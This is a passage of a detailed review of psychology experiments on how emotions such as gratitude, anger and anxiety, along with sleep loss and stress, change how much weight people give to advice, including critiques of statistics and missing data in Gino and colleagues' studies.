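Before making their second guesses in Experiment 2, participants rated their trust in "Participant 11", whose estimates they were about to see. They knew only that this person had taken part in the same study. On a ten-item scale adapted from the 2005 experiments, grateful participants averaged 4.67 out of 7, neutral ones 2.84 and angry ones 2.39. The difference between the grateful and neutral groups (d = 2.51) means that, if the ratings follow a bell curve, the average grateful participant trusted Participant 11 more than 99% of the neutral participants did. Dunn and Schweitzer had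 found a gap of only 0.71 points between the same two emotional states when students rated an acquaintance.

Gino and Schweitzer then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. They compared the grateful and angry groups in three regressions:

1. Grateful participants gave advice 0.34 more weight than angry ones.
2. Grateful participants scored 2.29 points higher on trust.
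3. With emotion and trust both in the equation, each extra point of trust went with 0.10 more weight on advice, and the remaining difference between the emotions fell to 0.12 (p = .06).

Multiplying 2.29 by 0.10 gives about 0.23, so trust statistically accounts for roughly two-thirds of the original 0.34. A Sobel test of whether this product differs reliably from zero gave p < .001.

These results are consistent with emotion changing trust and trust changing the use of advice. They cannot establish this, because the researchers assigned the emotions at random but only measured trust. Gratitude may also have made people less confident in their own guesses, and less confident people may have given higher trust ratings. The regressions could then look much the same even if trust had no effect on the use of advice. This is a realistic possibility, since confidence affects the use of advice in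 other experiments. The researchers asked about trust before the second guesses, so the ratings came first, but confidence could still explain the results.

The analysis also leaves out the neutral group, so it does not directly test whether angry people take less advice because they trust the adviser less. Angry participants scored 0.45 points lower on trust than neutral ones. If each point of trust raises the weight of advice by 0.10, that difference would lower the weight by about 0.045, a little over half of the observed drop of 0.08. A more direct test would be to change trust itself, for instance by giving some participants good evidence that the adviser is reliable, and then see whether the film clip still affected how much weight they gave the advice.

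Myers and Tingley (2016), in *The Influence of Emotion on Trust*, measured trust with money instead of ratings. One participant received $5 and chose how much to send to a randomly assigned partner. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the partner chose how much to give back. Anger and guilt appeared to have no effect on the amount people sent, while anxiety reduced it. Myers and Tingley conclude that negative emotions reduce trust only when they make people feel uncertain about their situation. If they are right, Dunn and Schweitzer's explanation, which depends on who caused the emotion, is incomplete or wrong.

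However, the result for anxiety also depends on a mediation analysis. Without it, anxiety would have seemed to increase trust. Myers and Tingley acknowledge in their supplement that the analysis rests on a strong assumption that nobody can test directly. They calculated that, to reverse the result, an unmeasured factor would have to explain 20% of the remaining variation in anxiety and 20% of the remaining variation in the money sent. Gino and Schweitzer report no comparable calculation for trust and advice.

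### Why gratitude improved accuracy

Participants' first guesses missed the true weights by about 22 to 24 pounds on average, while the advice was never off by more than 10 pounds. Participants who knew this should have given the advice a weight of roughly 0.9. They had no way of knowing it, and even the grateful group relied on the advice much less than that, so being more receptive made their final guesses more accurate. In the first experiment, the final guesses were off by 13.6 pounds in the gratitude group, 17.3 in the neutral group and 19.4 in the anger group.

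The same shift does harm when the advice is bad. Suppose a participant first guesses 160 pounds and then sees advice of 200. The weights from the first experiment would give these final guesses:

| Emotion | Final guess | Error if the person weighs 195 | Error if the person weighs 155 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 167 | 28 | 12 |
| Neutral | 171 | 24 | 16 |
| Gratitude | 182 | 13 | 27 |

If the person weighs 155 pounds, the angry participant does best. Gino and Schweitzer never gave anyone bad advice, so they could not tell whether grateful people would notice it. A grateful leader might accept a reckless proposal as readily as a sound warning.

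It is less clear whether anger made people less accurate. Gino and Schweitzer claim in their abstract that neutral participants were more accurate than angry ones, but they report no test of that difference. Their means and standard deviations imply a t-value of about 0.9 in each experiment, and it would need to be about 2 to be significant. Angry participants improved slightly more than neutral ones in the first experiment (by 4.65 pounds against 4.53) and less in the second (3.49 against 5.46).

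### Emotions that come from the decision itself

Gino and Schweitzer expect integral emotions, which the decision itself provokes, to have a stronger effect than incidental emotions, which come from something else. They expect this because incidental emotions tend to fade, and people can sometimes trace them to their true source and set them aside.

The 2005 experiments give some reason to doubt this. Dunn and Schweitzer found that anger did not reduce people's trust in a third party when they were reminded of the source of their anger. A president who is angry about a foreign government's ultimatum knows who made him angry, and his advisers are third parties. He probably also knows them well, and emotion did not affect participants' trust in people they knew well. His anger could therefore reduce his trust in his advisers less than a film clip reduced students' trust in a stranger.

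But anger can affect the use of advice without affecting trust. If anger makes the president want to retaliate, he may reject advice to wait, even from someone he trusts completely, and welcome advice to strike. A warning can also make him angry at the adviser, perhaps because it sounds disloyal. He would not be misattributing that anger, so reminding him of its source would not help. Gino and Schweitzer predict that advisers who provoke anger will have less influence, but the adviser in their experiments was a stranger who had provoked nobody.

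To test their claim, researchers would have to use a film to make some people angry and the decision itself to make others equally angry, then give both groups the same advice. If some of the advice was to act and some to wait, the experiment could also show whether integral anger makes people use all advice less, or only advice to wait.

### Inconsistencies in the printed statistics

Some of the statistics in the 2008 article are inconsistent. When researchers compare three groups, they report two numbers called degrees of freedom, and the second should equal the number of participants minus three. The first experiment had 109 participants and the second had 107, so the values should be 106 and 104. The article reports these values for its tests of accuracy, but for its main tests of advice taking it reports (2, 91) and (2, 103), which correspond to 94 and 106 participants. The table of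 average weights still includes all 109 and 107. The same figures appear in Gino and Schweitzer's manuscript.

The article also contains smaller errors. It describes the difference in accuracy between grateful and neutral participants in Experiment 2 as significant, although the p-value is .097. For one check on the film clips, it reports a t-value of 4.64 and a p-value of .006, but the correct p-value is far below .001. The diagrams of the mediation analyses label the coefficients as standardized, but several match the raw differences between group averages.

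The comparisons between pairs of groups, however, agree closely with the printed means and standard deviations, including those for the weight of advice. The article does not explain the mismatch in the main tests, and the reason is unknown. Schweitzer cannot settle the matter, since he says he never had the raw data.

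## Anxiety: the eight experiments published in 2012

Dunn and Schweitzer explained the effects of anger and gratitude by pointing out that both emotions are usually about other people, and so affect trust. Anxiety does not fit this explanation well, since people are often anxious about a situation rather than a person. In *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern*, Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer (2012) proposed that an emotion's effect on advice-taking depends on how certain it makes people feel. They expected anxious people to take more advice than people in a neutral state, although the 2008 experiments had found that angry people take less.

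They tested this in eight experiments with 979 participants in total. Brooks included the article as a chapter of her doctoral thesis, which describes each experiment at length. Neither she nor Schweitzer has the data needed to reproduce the results, according to Many Co-Authors, a project that records where the data in Gino's joint papers came from.

### Certainty and self-confidence

The theory draws on Smith and Ellsworth (1985), who distinguished emotions by the beliefs that accompany them as well as by how pleasant they are. An angry person feels sure about what has happened, while an anxious person feels unsure and has little sense of control over what will happen next.

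People who treat their feelings as information may take this uncertainty as a sign that their own judgment is poor, even when a film clip caused the uncertainty. Gino and colleagues argue that anxiety lowers self-confidence in this way, and that people with little confidence ask for advice and rely on it. Anger should raise confidence, so that people seek advice less and rely on it less.

The theory also predicts that anxious people will be worse at telling good advice from bad. Suppose two people guess that a jar holds $10 in coins. One is confident and considers $8 to $12 plausible, while the other is unsure and considers $4 to $16 plausible. If an adviser says $15, the confident person will think the advice is wrong and the unsure person will think it is reasonable. Both would reject advice of $40, so by this reasoning anxiety should make people accept moderately bad advice but not absurd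 advice.

### Asking for advice and using it

In Experiment 1, 102 students did the weight-guessing task from the 2008 experiments. Between the two rounds of guesses, the anxious group watched a mountain-climbing accident from the film *Vertical Limit*, and the neutral group watched the same kind of fish documentary as before.

Before guessing again, participants could choose whether to see another person's estimates, which were always within 5% of the truth. In the anxious group, 47 of 52 (90%) asked to see them, compared with 36 of 50 (72%) in the neutral group. Those who asked gave the advice an average weight of 0.55 in the anxious group and 0.39 in the neutral group.

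The second comparison leaves out everyone who declined advice, so its groups are no longer strictly randomly assigned. But the people who declined probably valued advice least, and more of them were in the neutral group, so leaving them out probably shrank the difference rather than created it. If they were included with a weight of 0 on advice, the averages would be about 0.50 for the anxious group and 0.28 for the neutral group.

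In Experiment 2, all 127 participants received advice, and a third group watched the clip that had made people angry in 2008. Experiment 4 used a different task and a different way of producing anxiety. In it, 122 students and other adults guessed the value of coins in a jar, then wrote about either an experience that had made them very anxious or how they usually spent their evenings.

| Experiment | Neutral: weight of advice | Anxious | Angry |
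|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (only those who asked for advice) | 0.39 | 0.55 | – |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.61 | – |

Experiment 2 is the best evidence that unpleasantness alone does not determine how people use advice, since anxiety raised the weight people gave to advice by as much as anger lowered it. Anger's effect was about one standard deviation, roughly twice as large as in 2008. The neutral group gave advice more weight than in 2008, which left more room for a decrease.

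Compared with the neutral clip, the climbing clip raised reported anxiety by about 1.3 standard deviations in a pilot study and 1.7 in Experiment 2, but by an oddly large 4.0 in Experiment 1. An effect of 4.0 means that the two groups' anxiety ratings hardly overlapped. The thesis does not explain why the same clips had a much larger effect in that experiment.

The neutral participants discounted advice about as much as people usually do, while the anxious ones gave it slightly more weight than their own opinion. With an adviser exactly as accurate as the judge, this difference would have little effect on accuracy. If everyone in Experiment 4 had used their group's average weight, the typical error would have fallen by 27% in the neutral group (weight 0.36) and by 28% in the anxious group (weight 0.61). The reductions are similar because the two weights are almost equally far from 0.5. Gino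 and colleagues made no prediction about accuracy, and the thesis does not report whether anxious participants were more or less accurate.

Experiment 3 tested advice about a choice instead of an estimate. The 79 participants had three minutes to solve a maths problem and could earn $5 by picking the right answer from five options. In the problem, two people start at opposite corners of a square track with 11-metre sides and run towards the same corner, one at 3 metres per second and the other at 5. Participants had to work out how far the faster runner has gone when they pass for the fourth time. The answer is 96.25 metres, because the runners have covered 154 metres between them by then and the faster one has run five-eighths of that. In a pilot study with 35 students, nobody solved the problem in three minutes, and only two solved it in five.

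Participants listened to music through headphones, either the theme from *Psycho* or part of Handel's *Water Music*. Before starting the problem, each received a handwritten note, supposedly from someone who had been given five minutes to work on it, recommending one of the answers. In the group that heard *Psycho*, 27 of 40 (68%) chose the recommended answer, compared with 16 of 39 (41%) in the group that heard Handel. Some would have chosen that answer without the note. If those who ignored the note picked at random, about 59% of the anxious group and 26% of the neutral group followed it.

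The experimenters introduced this task as a study of performance under time pressure, but both groups had three minutes, so the result does not show how a deadline affects the use of advice. Participants also read the note before forming their own answer, which put them in the same position as Kruglanski's jurors who had little basis for an opinion. Noise made those jurors easier to persuade.

### Telling good advice from bad

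The remaining experiments all used the jars of coins and the writing task, but varied the quality of the advice or the adviser. To decide what counted as bad advice, the researchers asked 79 people to guess the value of the coins in three jars. These guesses were $2.30 too low on average. The researchers used this average as the "reasonable" advice and values two standard deviations above and below it as unreasonable advice. The high value was $5.29 above the truth and the low value was $9.90 below it.

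In Experiment 5a, 103 adults rated how accurate and reasonable an adviser's estimates were without making estimates of their own. In Experiment 5c, 118 students learned how often their adviser had been right before. In Experiment 6, 139 students learned how their adviser was paid.

| Experiment and measure | Advice or adviser | Neutral | Anxious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5a: rated quality (1 to 7) | Reasonable advice | 5.44 | 5.56 |
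| | Advice that was much too high | 3.86 | 5.29 |
| 5c: weight of advice | Right 80% of the time | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| | Right 50% of the time | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| 6: weight of advice | Paid for accuracy | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| | Paid more when the participant guessed too high | 0.15 | 0.61 |

Anxious participants in Experiment 5a rated the two kinds of advice almost equally, while neutral participants clearly preferred the reasonable advice. Brooks's abstract calls the bad advice in these experiments "obviously bad", which is an exaggeration, since neutral participants gave it an average rating of 3.86, close to the middle of the scale. The result fits the theory's prediction about moderately bad advice, but does not show how anxious people would respond to absurd advice.

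Experiment 5b tested whether people act on such ratings. The researchers gave 189 students advice that was reasonable, too high or too low. Neutral students gave the unreasonable advice less weight than the reasonable advice (p < .02), while anxious students showed no significant difference (p = .93). The effect could still be similar in both groups, because a direct comparison of the groups gave p = .08, above the usual threshold of .05.

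Whether this receptiveness hurt accuracy would depend on the direction of the advice's error. A student who guessed $2.30 too low, as the average person in the pilot study did, and then heard the advice that was $5.29 too high would get almost exactly the right answer by giving the advice a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0.6, typical of anxious participants in the other experiments, would leave the student about $2.25 too high, hardly better off than before. With the advice that was $9.90 too low, a weight of 0.6 would increase the error from $2.30 to nearly $6.90.

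Experiment 5c gives the clearest evidence that anxiety reduces discernment. Some students were told that their adviser's earlier guesses had been within 25 cents of the truth 80% of the time, and others were told 50%. Everyone saw the same advice. Neutral students gave the better adviser three times as much weight as the worse one, while anxious students weighted the two about equally. In this experiment, the direct comparison between the groups was significant (p < .05).

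The following example uses the weights from Experiment 5c but gives the two advisers different advice. Suppose the true value is 100 and the participant first guesses 80. The better adviser says 98, and the worse one says 140.

| Advice | Neutral: final estimate (error) | Anxious: final estimate (error) |
|---|---|---|
| 98, from the better adviser | 86.1 (13.9) | 90.1 (9.9) |
| 140, from the worse adviser | 86.6 (13.4) | 116 (16.0) |

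The anxious participant gains more from the good advice and is made less accurate by the bad advice. With one adviser of each kind, the anxious participant's average error is 13.0 and the neutral participant's is 13.6, so a person can lose all ability to tell good advice from bad and still be slightly more accurate overall. The worse adviser harms the anxious participant more than the neutral participant only if the advice is below 80 or above about 136.

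The "worse" adviser in Experiment 5c also probably did not deserve to be ignored. Students were told that this adviser came within 25 cents half the time. An ordinary person would do so only about 4% of the time, if people's guesses follow a bell curve with the average and spread found in the pilot study. Anyone who believed what they had been told should probably have relied heavily on both advisers. By that standard, the neutral students were more discerning than the anxious students but made the bigger mistake, because they gave the worse adviser a weight of only 0.11.

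The experiment is also too small to show that anxiety removes discernment completely. Each of the four groups had about 30 students, and the weights they gave to advice varied widely. The results are compatible with anxious students giving the better adviser up to about 0.17 more weight than the worse one, not far below the difference of 0.23 among neutral students.

Experiment 6 examined conflicts of interest. Some participants read that their adviser would earn $1 for every 25 cents by which the participant's estimate exceeded the true value. Others read that the adviser would earn $1 if the estimate was within 25 cents of the truth. All participants were told that the adviser had extra information about the jars, and received the same reasonable advice. Neutral participants gave less weight to the adviser who would profit from a high estimate, while anxious participants did not. The direct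 comparison was again only marginally significant (p < .07).

Gino and colleagues then looked only at participants whose first guess was below the advice, because advice from someone who wants a high estimate is suspect mainly when it is higher than the participant's own guess. In this smaller group the direct comparison was significant (p < .05). But the printed degrees of freedom imply that the group contained 45 of the 70 anxious participants and 31 of the 69 neutral ones. If participants made their first guesses before the writing task, as in the earlier experiments, the two proportions should differ only by chance, and a gap this large would occur by chance only two or three times in a hundred. The result is therefore weak evidence that anxious people overlook conflicts of interest.

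### Is low self-confidence the reason?

Anxious participants reported less confidence than neutral ones in every experiment for which the thesis gives confidence ratings, except Experiment 3. For that experiment, the text states that anxiety lowered confidence, but the printed averages are 3.62 for the anxious group and 3.00 for the neutral group. The two averages have probably been swapped. The mediation table gives a coefficient of −.32 for the effect of anxiety on confidence, which is negative, as the text implies, and the right size for a difference of this kind. The abstract of the published article also states that anxiety lowered confidence, and cites Experiment 3.

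In Experiment 2, angry participants were the most confident (4.84 out of 7), followed by neutral ones (4.09) and anxious ones (3.21). When Gino and colleagues included confidence in their regression, the effect of anxiety on the use of advice fell by about two-thirds and that of anger by about three-fifths. The 2008 article attributed a similar share of the difference between grateful and angry participants to trust. The thesis reports no measure of trust in any of the eight experiments, so it remains unclear whether angry people ignore advice because they distrust the adviser, feel sure of themselves, or both.

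Anxious people might also take more advice because they cannot think clearly enough to evaluate it. Gino and colleagues tested this explanation in Experiment 4 with the Stroop task, in which people type the colour a word is printed in and ignore its meaning. When the word named a different colour, the anxious group slowed down by 8.33 seconds and the neutral group by 3.85. But participants who slowed down more did not give advice significantly more weight (p = .29), while less confident participants did (p < .001).

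Experiment 4 is evidence against the idea that anxious people use more advice because their thinking is impaired. It could not test whether impaired thinking is why they fail to recognize bad advice, because everyone received the same kind of advice. Impaired thinking might have little effect on how much weight people give advice on average and still stop them from noticing that an adviser has a poor record or a financial interest.

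There is also little evidence that low confidence explains why anxious participants treated the two advisers alike. The thesis does not report a test of this explanation. In Experiment 5c, controlling for confidence reduced the effect of anxiety on ratings of the advice by only about a seventh.

Even for the average use of advice, the evidence is weaker than it looks from the statistics. In Experiments 2 and 3, participants said whether they agreed with statements such as "I have no doubt my estimates are close to the true values." Someone who agrees with this has almost said that they do not need advice, so it is unsurprising that the answers predict how much advice people use. In Experiment 1, the statements were more general, such as "I feel capable", and the answers predicted only moderately well who would ask for advice.

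As in the 2008 study of trust, the researchers measured the supposed cause, in this case confidence, without changing it. A better test would be to raise some anxious people's confidence and see whether anxiety still affected them. Brooks and Schweitzer did this for bargaining, in experiments reported in another chapter of the thesis. They used a test of negotiating aptitude to make some participants feel they were good negotiators, then measured how long participants stayed in a bargaining task. Among those with average confidence, anxious participants left after 14 seconds and neutral ones after 24. Among those with high confidence, both groups stayed for about 28 seconds. The result makes it more plausible that confidence plays a causal role in taking advice, although leaving a negotiation is a different behavior.

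Research on power also supports the link between confidence and advice. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* reports four studies, including a survey in which professionals rated their own power and confidence, and co-workers rated how much advice the professionals took. More powerful people took less advice in all four studies, apparently partly because they were more confident. In the last study they were also less accurate. The researchers changed participants' sense of power in two of the studies, but here too the evidence for the role of confidence comes from a mediation analysis.

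Researchers could change confidence directly by giving people feedback. PsyPost's *Anxious depressed individuals underestimate themselves even when they're right* describes two experiments in which mostly positive feedback made participants more confident and mostly negative feedback made them less confident, although their accuracy did not change. If anxious people who received positive feedback gave advice no more weight than calm people did, that would be much stronger evidence for the theory.

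Anxious people may also take advice because they want company or comfort. *Influence of anxiety and the degree of benevolence on advice-taking* argues that they look for emotional support as well as information, and that a kind adviser can provide it. Gino and colleagues also mention a need for social contact as a possible reason. This need could add to the effect of low confidence, but it is unlikely to be the main explanation for their results, because their advisers were anonymous strangers who supplied only a number or a letter.

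Myers and Tingley concluded that anxiety reduces trust, which should make anxious people take less advice. If they are right, participants' loss of self-confidence in Gino's experiments outweighed this effect. Anxiety might not have the same result when people have more reason to distrust an adviser, such as one who opposes their plans.

### Anxiety about the decision itself

All eight experiments used incidental anxiety, which is anxiety caused by something unrelated to the decision. Brooks and Schweitzer told Knowledge at Wharton that anxiety about the decision itself is more complicated and invasive to study. Gino and colleagues suggest that anxiety might affect the use of advice more when the decision matters personally to the person making it.

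Anxiety about a decision can also be justified. A minister who knows too little about a threat is right to be anxious and to rely more on advisers, so the same increase in the weight of advice could be a mistake in the laboratory but good judgment in a crisis.

Warning someone that their plan may end badly can itself make them anxious. If this lowers their confidence, they should become more receptive to the warning, but also to the next adviser, who may tell them to go ahead. Janis and Mann describe similar reversals in hypervigilant people. None of the eight experiments gave participants two advisers who disagreed, so they cannot show which one an anxious person would follow.

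The participants also had no plan to defend. The need for closure tends to make hurried people more confident in a view they already hold, while anxiety made these participants less confident in guesses they had little reason to value. A leader with a deadline and a prepared plan may feel both effects at once, and the experiments do not show which would be stronger. Schweitzer suggests that people postpone major decisions until they are relaxed, which is rarely possible in an emergency.

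## Later tests and the missing data, 2009 to 2026

When Kalker (2020) reviewed the subject in *Influence of Emotions on Advice Taking and Emotional Intelligence as Potential Moderator*, there were only three papers on how particular emotions affect the use of advice. Gino was the first author of two, and De Hooge, Verlegh and Tzioti (2014) wrote the third, *Emotions in advice taking*. Tzioti had already described three related experiments in her doctoral thesis, and other researchers have studied envy, sleep loss and stress. The studies by researchers other than Gino now matter more because her co-authors do not have the data behind her 2008 and 2012 papers.

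### Emotions about oneself and about others

De Hooge and colleagues argue that how people use advice depends on whether an emotion feels good or bad and whether it is about oneself or someone else. Gratitude and anger are usually about other people, while pride and shame are about oneself. They therefore expect people to take more advice when they feel good about others or bad about themselves, and less when they feel bad about others or good about themselves.

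In 2012, Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer proposed an explanation based on people's feelings of certainty and their confidence in their own judgment. They made predictions only for anxiety and anger, so the other entries in the last column below extend their reasoning.

| Emotion | Prediction if valence and target decide | Prediction if certainty and confidence decide |
|---|---|---|
| Anger at someone else | Less advice | Less advice |
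| Anger at oneself | More advice | Less advice, if all anger brings certainty |
| Gratitude | More advice | Unclear |
| Shame | More advice | More advice, if shame lowers confidence |
| Pride | Less advice | Less advice |
| Anxiety | Unclear, unless the anxiety is about oneself | More advice |

The two explanations make the same predictions about pride and shame, so anger at oneself is a better test of them. A man who is furious with himself for missing a train is certain about what happened and whose fault it was. He should take little advice if certainty determines how much people take, but more if the target of the emotion does. Kalker reports that in the last of de Hooge's five experiments, people who were angry at themselves took more advice than people who were angry at others.

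This result favours de Hooge's explanation but does not rule out the other. The man on the platform may be certain about what went wrong and still have lost confidence in his own judgment. Gino and colleagues could reply that confidence matters more than certainty, but they would then need to explain separately when the two differ.

De Hooge's first two experiments are harder to interpret. In the first, participants answered a question for a chance to win $25, and the computer supposedly picked one person's answer at random to stand for the whole group. To produce gratitude, the researchers set a difficult question and had the computer pick a correct answer. To produce anger, they set an easy sum and had it pick a wrong one. The grateful participants took more advice than the angry ones. In the second experiment, participants took an intelligence test and saw everyone's results. Some learned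 that they had scored "insufficient" while the others had done well (shame), and others learned the reverse (pride). The ashamed participants took more advice than the proud ones.

Both procedures also gave participants information about ability. Someone who has just done worse than everyone else in the room has good reason to listen to them, whether or not he feels ashamed. De Hooge and colleagues found that participants' view of the adviser's ability mediated the effects, which fits an emotional explanation and this simpler one equally well. The same pattern appeared in their fourth experiment, which is more convincing because participants recalled a time when they had felt good or bad about themselves or others, and so learned nothing about their adviser.

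Kalker raises another difficulty. In the first two experiments, participants marked their preference between two options only after seeing the advice, so the researchers did not know what each person would have chosen without it. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, but if an emotion changed which option people liked, that would still look like a change in their use of advice. The third experiment measured the weight of advice by comparing people's estimates before and after they saw the advice, and the results were similar.

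The role of perceived ability is also hard to reconcile with Dunn and Schweitzer's 2005 trust experiments, in which people trusted others about equally after writing about guilt or pride. Perhaps emotions about oneself affect how able other people seem but not how honest they seem, and the experiments' questions were mostly about honesty.

### When the emotion is about the adviser

Gino and Schweitzer did not test their prediction that integral emotions have stronger effects than incidental ones. In her 2010 thesis, *Let Me Give You a Piece of Advice*, Tzioti tested one version of the idea by changing who gave the advice.

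In Tzioti's first experiment, 90 students played a junior marketing manager and estimated three months of sales for two new coffee blends. They spent about ten minutes writing about a time when they had felt very grateful or very angry. They then saw a colleague's estimates and could revise their own. Tzioti asked some of them to imagine that the colleague was the person who had made them feel that way, and the others to imagine that the colleague was a stranger.

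The other two experiments used short stories. In one, 88 students decided how strongly to recommend launching a brand of potato chips in Italy. They read that a colleague called Thomas had offered to help them with a personal problem. In the anger version, they accepted his help and it made things worse. In the shame version, they refused it and made things worse themselves. In the third, 86 students chose between branding strategies for ice cream. They first read about an earlier project that had succeeded because of a colleague called John (gratitude) or because of their own work, which John admired (pride). The advice then came either from the colleague in the story or from one who knew nothing about it.

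| Experiment | Emotion | Weight of advice from the person in the story or memory | Weight of advice from someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gratitude | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| 1 | Anger | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| 2 | Anger | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 2 | Shame | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 3 | Gratitude | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Pride | 0.08 | 0.28 |

When the adviser was part of the story or memory, the emotions had large effects in the directions that de Hooge and her co-authors later predicted. Every difference was reversed when the adviser was someone else. Angry students gave a stranger's advice slightly more weight than grateful or ashamed students did, but all of these reversed differences could easily be due to chance.

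In 2008, Gino and Schweitzer reported that grateful people gave a stranger's advice 0.34 to 0.38 more weight than angry people did. In Tzioti's first experiment, grateful students gave it 0.09 less weight than angry students did. With 22 or 23 students in each group, the margin of error is about 0.18 in either direction, so her data are hard to reconcile with an effect as large as the one reported in 2008.

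Two features of Tzioti's study may explain the difference. Her students rated their emotions before they saw the advice, which may have weakened the effect, while Gino and Schweitzer asked about emotions at the end. Her students also had to imagine both the job and the colleague. Weak emotion is an unlikely explanation, because the angry group rated their anger at 8.5 out of 10 and the grateful group rated their gratitude at 8.7. Tzioti presents the result as support for her theory and does not discuss its conflict with the earlier result.

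Several of her printed p-values also need correcting, because they are right only for one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the expected direction. With ordinary two-sided tests, only two of the six comparisons between an involved and an uninvolved adviser remain significant. The broader finding still holds, because the test of whether the emotions had different effects for the two kinds of adviser gives a p-value of about .01 or lower in all three experiments.

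Even so, anger may have little to do with it. Thomas's help had made things worse, which is a sensible reason to doubt his advice. John's help had made a branding project succeed, and the new decision was also about branding. Students who had refused Thomas's offer and regretted it had a reason to accept the next one. A calm person who knew this might give the advice much the same weight. Tzioti would have needed a group that read about the same events without becoming emotional to separate the effects of the emotions from those of the events.

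The experiments still give some support to the distinction between a leader's anger at an opponent and anger at an adviser. Students who were angry at someone other than their adviser were not especially reluctant to take advice, while those who had to listen to Thomas took almost none. The comparison is imperfect because Thomas had let the students down, and an adviser who objects to a plan may have done nothing wrong.

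### Anger, envy and other people's reasons

Anger could make an adviser's reasons harder to appreciate by reducing perspective-taking, or working out how a situation looks to somebody else. In *Losing your temper and your perspective*, Yip and Schweitzer found in six studies that angry people did this less than comparison groups, which included people who felt neutral or sad. Reminding participants where their anger came from weakened the effect, just as a similar reminder had weakened the effect of emotion on trust in a 2005 study.

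Yip and Schweitzer also examined anger at the person whose view participants had to consider. That person first provoked the participants, then dealt with them on an unrelated matter. This anger also reduced perspective-taking. The result is more relevant to arguments between a leader and an adviser than the 2008 findings from film clips, but it does not show how anger affects the use of advice, because nobody in these studies had to decide how far to follow a recommendation.

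Their explanation is that anger raises arousal, which makes people rely on quick, self-centred thinking. If so, other agitated states should have the same effect, and they cite studies in which happiness and anxiety also reduced perspective-taking. Yet anxious participants in the 2012 experiments took more advice, so perspective-taking cannot by itself determine how much advice people use. It might have more effect on how well they use it. A person too anxious to consider why an adviser holds an opinion could still adopt that opinion, and would find it hard to notice if it was poorly founded.

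One remedy is to recognize where a feeling comes from and set it aside. Kalker expected emotionally intelligent people to be better at this, but found no evidence that emotional intelligence made a difference among 152 people recruited online, who were angry, grateful or in a neutral state. The sample was small for testing whether an emotion's effect varied from person to person, which takes more people than testing whether the effect exists.

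If de Hooge's explanation is right, envy should make people take less advice, because it feels bad and is about someone else. Ronayne and Sgroi (2018), in *When Good Advice is Ignored*, measured envy in a pre-registered online experiment with 1,578 participants. They completed a task of skill and a task of luck, and their answers determined their chance of winning a $0.50 bonus. Participants could then replace their answers with another participant's. The researchers told them how this would change their chances, so they knew whether the advice was good.

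Participants accepted bad advice less than 3% of the time but turned down good advice about 25% of the time. When they turned down good advice, they were choosing a lower chance of winning, so uncertainty about the adviser's competence cannot explain the refusals.

In the skill task, people who were more envious followed good advice more often. Ronayne and Sgroi estimate that the least envious participants would follow it 71% of the time and the most envious 93%. De Hooge's explanation seems to predict the opposite. However, Ronayne and Sgroi measured envy as a lasting trait, and momentary envy may work differently. Envious participants may also have wanted to catch up with the adviser, which they could do only by taking the advice.

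When advisers earned $100 instead of the usual $0.50, people accepted good advice about 5.5 percentage points less often, and envy no longer made a detectable difference in the skill task. Paying advisers an extra $0.50 each time someone took their advice had no detectable effect, so participants did not seem to be refusing advice in order to deprive the adviser of money.

The same experiment bears more directly on people who already have a plan. Ronayne and Sgroi used a questionnaire to measure how prone participants were to the sunk-cost fallacy, which is continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it. The most prone participants followed good advice 21 percentage points less often than the least prone in the luck task, and 16 points less often in the skill task. Participants had spent only a few minutes on their answers. A separate measure of general stubbornness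 did not predict who would refuse the advice.

### Sleep loss

Governments in a crisis are often short of sleep as well as time. Häusser, Leder and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, studied how one night without sleep affects the use of advice from better and worse advisers. They randomly assigned 96 students to stay awake in the laboratory or sleep normally at home, and used wrist monitors to check that they did.

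The next morning, the students estimated 30 distances between European cities, such as Paris and Amsterdam, and revised each estimate after seeing advice. They knew that one adviser had ranked 7th out of 100 people on this task and the other 52nd. The better adviser's estimates were wrong by 16% on average and the worse adviser's by 55%.

| Adviser's rank | Weight of advice after normal sleep | Weight of advice after no sleep |
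|---|---|---|
| 7th of 100 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 52nd of 100 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

Overall, the sleepless students gave advice a weight of 0.43, compared with 0.34 for the rested students. Most of the increase went to the worse adviser, and the increase for the better adviser was not statistically significant (p = .12). The sleepless students were therefore somewhat less discerning: the gap between the weights they gave the two advisers was 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the rested students. They still clearly preferred the better adviser, unlike the anxious students of 2012, who treated a good and a mediocre adviser alike.

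Häusser and colleagues doubt that tired people could not tell the advisers apart, because the screen showed who was speaking on every trial. They suggest that the students knew they were not at their best and deliberately relied more on help. Earlier studies support this by showing that people who have lost sleep tend to notice that their performance has declined, but the experimenters did not measure confidence. They also suggest that tired people may find it harder to resist influence of any kind.

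The sleepless students' first estimates were off by an average of 52%, slightly worse than the rested students' 46% (p = .07). Using the better adviser's advice cut the average error to about 23% in both groups. With the worse adviser, the sleepless students seemed to improve less than the rested students despite using more of the advice, but the difference in improvement could easily be due to chance.

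Both groups probably used too little advice. If the students' errors were unrelated to the advisers', the ideal weight would be about 0.9 for the better adviser and between 0.4 and 0.5 for the worse one. The students started far below these weights, so sleep loss brought them closer by increasing their use of advice. The same increase would have made them less accurate if they had started above these weights, or if the worse adviser had been much worse.

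These results resemble the 2012 results for anxiety in direction, but the effect on average use was smaller. They also differ from the results for tired students, who asked for less information when judging a job applicant. Asking for documents takes effort, while the students in this experiment saw the advice without having to ask. A sleep-deprived leader may likewise listen to advisers in the room but not send for others.

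### Acute stress

Driskell and Salas's experiment, in which sailors who expected tear gas became more willing to follow a partner, is still one of the few on stress and advice. Cingl (2018), in *Social learning under acute stress*, points out that it included no evidence that the sailors were actually stressed. His experiment used three measures to confirm that participants were stressed, and found no effect of stress.

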